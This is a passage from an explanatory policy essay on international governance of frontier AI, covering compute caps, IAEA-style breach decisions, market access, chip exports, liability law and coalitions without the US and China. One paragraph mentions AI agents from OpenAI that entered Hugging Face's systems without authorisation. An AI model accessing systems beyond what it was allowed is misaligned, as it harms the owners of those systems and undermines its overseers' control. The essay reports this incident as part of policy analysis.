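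MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. It would also require supervision of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen such chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach the cap in about five years, and more efficient methods would shorten the time. The low threshold leaves the coalition a margin for clusters it fails to find, but it would also bring thousands of universities and ordinary companies under supervision.

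Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A paper on more efficient training might do both, even if its author only wanted to save electricity. Without this ban, better training methods would gradually make the cap ineffective. But the ban would let an international body decide what computer scientists may study, a power that many people who fear superintelligence would still hesitate to grant. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

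### Who decides that a line has been crossed?

An inspector who trusts the records can calculate whether a developer has stayed under a compute cap. Most other limits require judgement, and at present the developer makes that judgement. For example, OpenAI took 26 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical to deciding that it was.

The IAEA avoids part of this delay because its inspectors don't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. Its standard, the "significant quantity", is the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of a bomb can't be excluded. Under a similar rule for AI, states would have met on 6 August instead of 1 September. The rule would also cause false alarms, but a meeting takes little effort, so governments could tolerate several unnecessary ones to get an early warning.

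Stopping a training run for months is much more expensive, and governments won't leave that decision to a technician. In the nuclear system, inspectors report what they found, a board of governments votes on whether it amounts to a breach, and the Security Council decides on the consequences. No member can veto the board's finding, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its response. If an AI agency followed this model, it could publicly find that an American or Chinese company had broken the rules, and the company's government could still veto any UN penalty.

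The agency's governing board would also have to act much faster. Qubit reported that, in some models of fully automated research, progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half, so a year's advance takes about five weeks. The IAEA's board normally meets about five times a year. At that rate of progress, AI could advance as much between meetings as it now does in two years.

As a remedy, governments could adapt the OPCW's voting rule and agree beforehand that when independent evaluators report a crossing, the developer suspends the activity for, say, 30 days unless a large majority of the board objects. A company could survive a mistaken suspension of that length, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 caused it no lasting harm that outsiders could see. This rule would give the evaluators great power, so governments would have to settle who appoints and pays them before the first dispute.

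### How could governments make anyone comply?

| Means | Who could use it | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Governments of large markets, above all the EU and the US | Companies that need foreign customers | Doesn't reach models that stay inside a company |
| Chip exports | The US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Developers that import their chips | Gives others little hold over the US |
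| Liability | Victims and courts | Companies with assets to lose | Comes after the harm |
| Sanctions | The Security Council or individual governments | Smaller states and companies based there | The US and China can veto UN sanctions |

Macron wants companies to accept the Paris principles before they get access to markets. Ten companies signed when the text came out on 9 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI did not. Macron's rule would put pressure on them, but any of them could satisfy it just by signing, because the Paris Call sets no dates or penalties. The rule would do more if market access depended on a test result or an audit.

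Nick Moës of The Future Society argues that the first places to regulate can change what companies do everywhere. According to El Cronista's *UN*, he reasons that training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will build one to the strictest standard rather than a separate one for each country. That is plausible for rules about training and testing, but less so for rules about features, which a company can switch off in one country. A company can also withhold a product from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its new image-reading Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

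A country that closes its market to an AI product also loses access to it. Europeans experienced a similar loss in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Accascina wrote that the Commerce Department let about a hundred American institutions use the company's most capable model two weeks later.

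The episode shows that a government can shut down a frontier product almost overnight, without a treaty and without other governments having a say. The G7 then discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, and Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might cut it off at any moment, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported. A shared rule on when a government may cut off access would therefore help American companies as well as their customers.

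Access to chips could be a reward for accepting international rules. Since 1992, the main suppliers of nuclear technology have generally sold it only to countries that accept full IAEA safeguards. Chip makers' governments could similarly supply countries that register their chips and admit inspectors. This would have little effect on the United States, which designs most of the chips. The Netherlands, which signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, could in theory put pressure on the United States by refusing to export the chip-printing machines that only ASML makes. But those machines contain American parts, and the Dutch government would risk a conflict it couldn't win. American export restrictions have also encouraged China to develop its own chips, and each further restriction adds to that incentive.

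Enforcing liability would not require inspectors, because victims bring the evidence. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, including AI. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless. Companies can't claim, so the rules wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, leaving one of the gaps that the Paris signatories could fill.

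Space law offers a precedent for damage across borders. A 1972 convention requires a state to pay for any harm its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars in 1981, half of what Canada had claimed. If a similar convention covered AI agents, Mottley's government could claim compensation from the United States for a hacked bank, which would give American officials a financial reason to supervise their laboratories, but the United States would first have to agree to the convention. No payment would be adequate for a catastrophe, and a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to fear a larger claim.

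### Would it be quicker to use existing law?

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the Call for Control is a distraction. He said politicians are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that the companies could carry on undisturbed during the years it would take to negotiate a global agreement. According to cash.ch, he wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. He expects the irresponsible conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

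The OPCW's history supports his point about the delay, since 17 years passed between the first talks and the first inspection. National legislators can act much faster. In 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Congress made American chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Those who wilfully certify false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress could also make chief executives of AI companies personally certify statements about their models' safety tests, with the same penalty for wilfully certifying false ones.

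But existing law covers less than Spielkamp suggests. The EU can fine a model's provider up to 3 per cent of its turnover, so only a company that takes in more than 33 billion euros a year could face a fine in the billions. The Act also exempts much of the testing done before release. The main American law against hacking punishes intentional break-ins. To prosecute OpenAI over the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company meant them to, and the investigators found no sign of that. Carelessness is a matter for civil courts, where California's attorney general has sued.

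Harsh personal penalties could also make companies hide their mistakes. American aviation regulators faced the same problem, and since 1976 they have usually spared pilots who report their own unintentional errors to a programme run by NASA. Those reports have helped to prevent accidents. A sensible AI law might therefore punish executives who conceal incidents and be lenient with those who report them promptly.

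Even if Europe and America enforced their laws perfectly, a European official couldn't inspect a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen, and a country's rivals couldn't be sure that it was obeying its own strict laws. Only an agreement between states can provide that assurance. Spielkamp's argument is a good reason to enforce national law now, but treaties take a long time, which is also a reason to start negotiating early. The two efforts compete for little except politicians' attention, and ICAO's audits show that an international body works better when it has competent national regulators to examine.

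### An agreement without the United States and China

Others object that rules on frontier AI are ineffective if the two leading countries stay out. This is largely true of a cap on training, because most of the largest training runs would continue as before even if thirty other governments complied. Scher and colleagues therefore put the United States and China at the head of their coalition.

The objection is weaker for the other functions. Kenya, Canada and Singapore can agree on a test, share incident reports and refuse to let their hospitals buy a model that fails the test, wherever its developer is based. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call as companies, so a coalition can also bargain with them directly. A coalition has less influence over a developer that publishes its model's weights, as several Chinese companies do, because users can download the model even if it is not on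 sale.

Large international bodies have also started without major powers. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, 23 years after it began work, and China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The United States was a driving force behind both from the beginning, but the present coalition lacks US leadership. Its members can offer the United States and China working tests and access to their markets, and hope that another serious incident makes joining seem worthwhile.

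They will have an opportunity in 2027, when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, to which both countries belong. Støre told Politico that the G7 and the G20 are more focused than the UN and that he would like both to take up the initiative. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the forefront of the British presidency and has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The G20 can't pass laws or send inspectors, but its finance ministers already rely on the money-laundering task force's lists and could ask for something similar on AI without waiting for a treaty.
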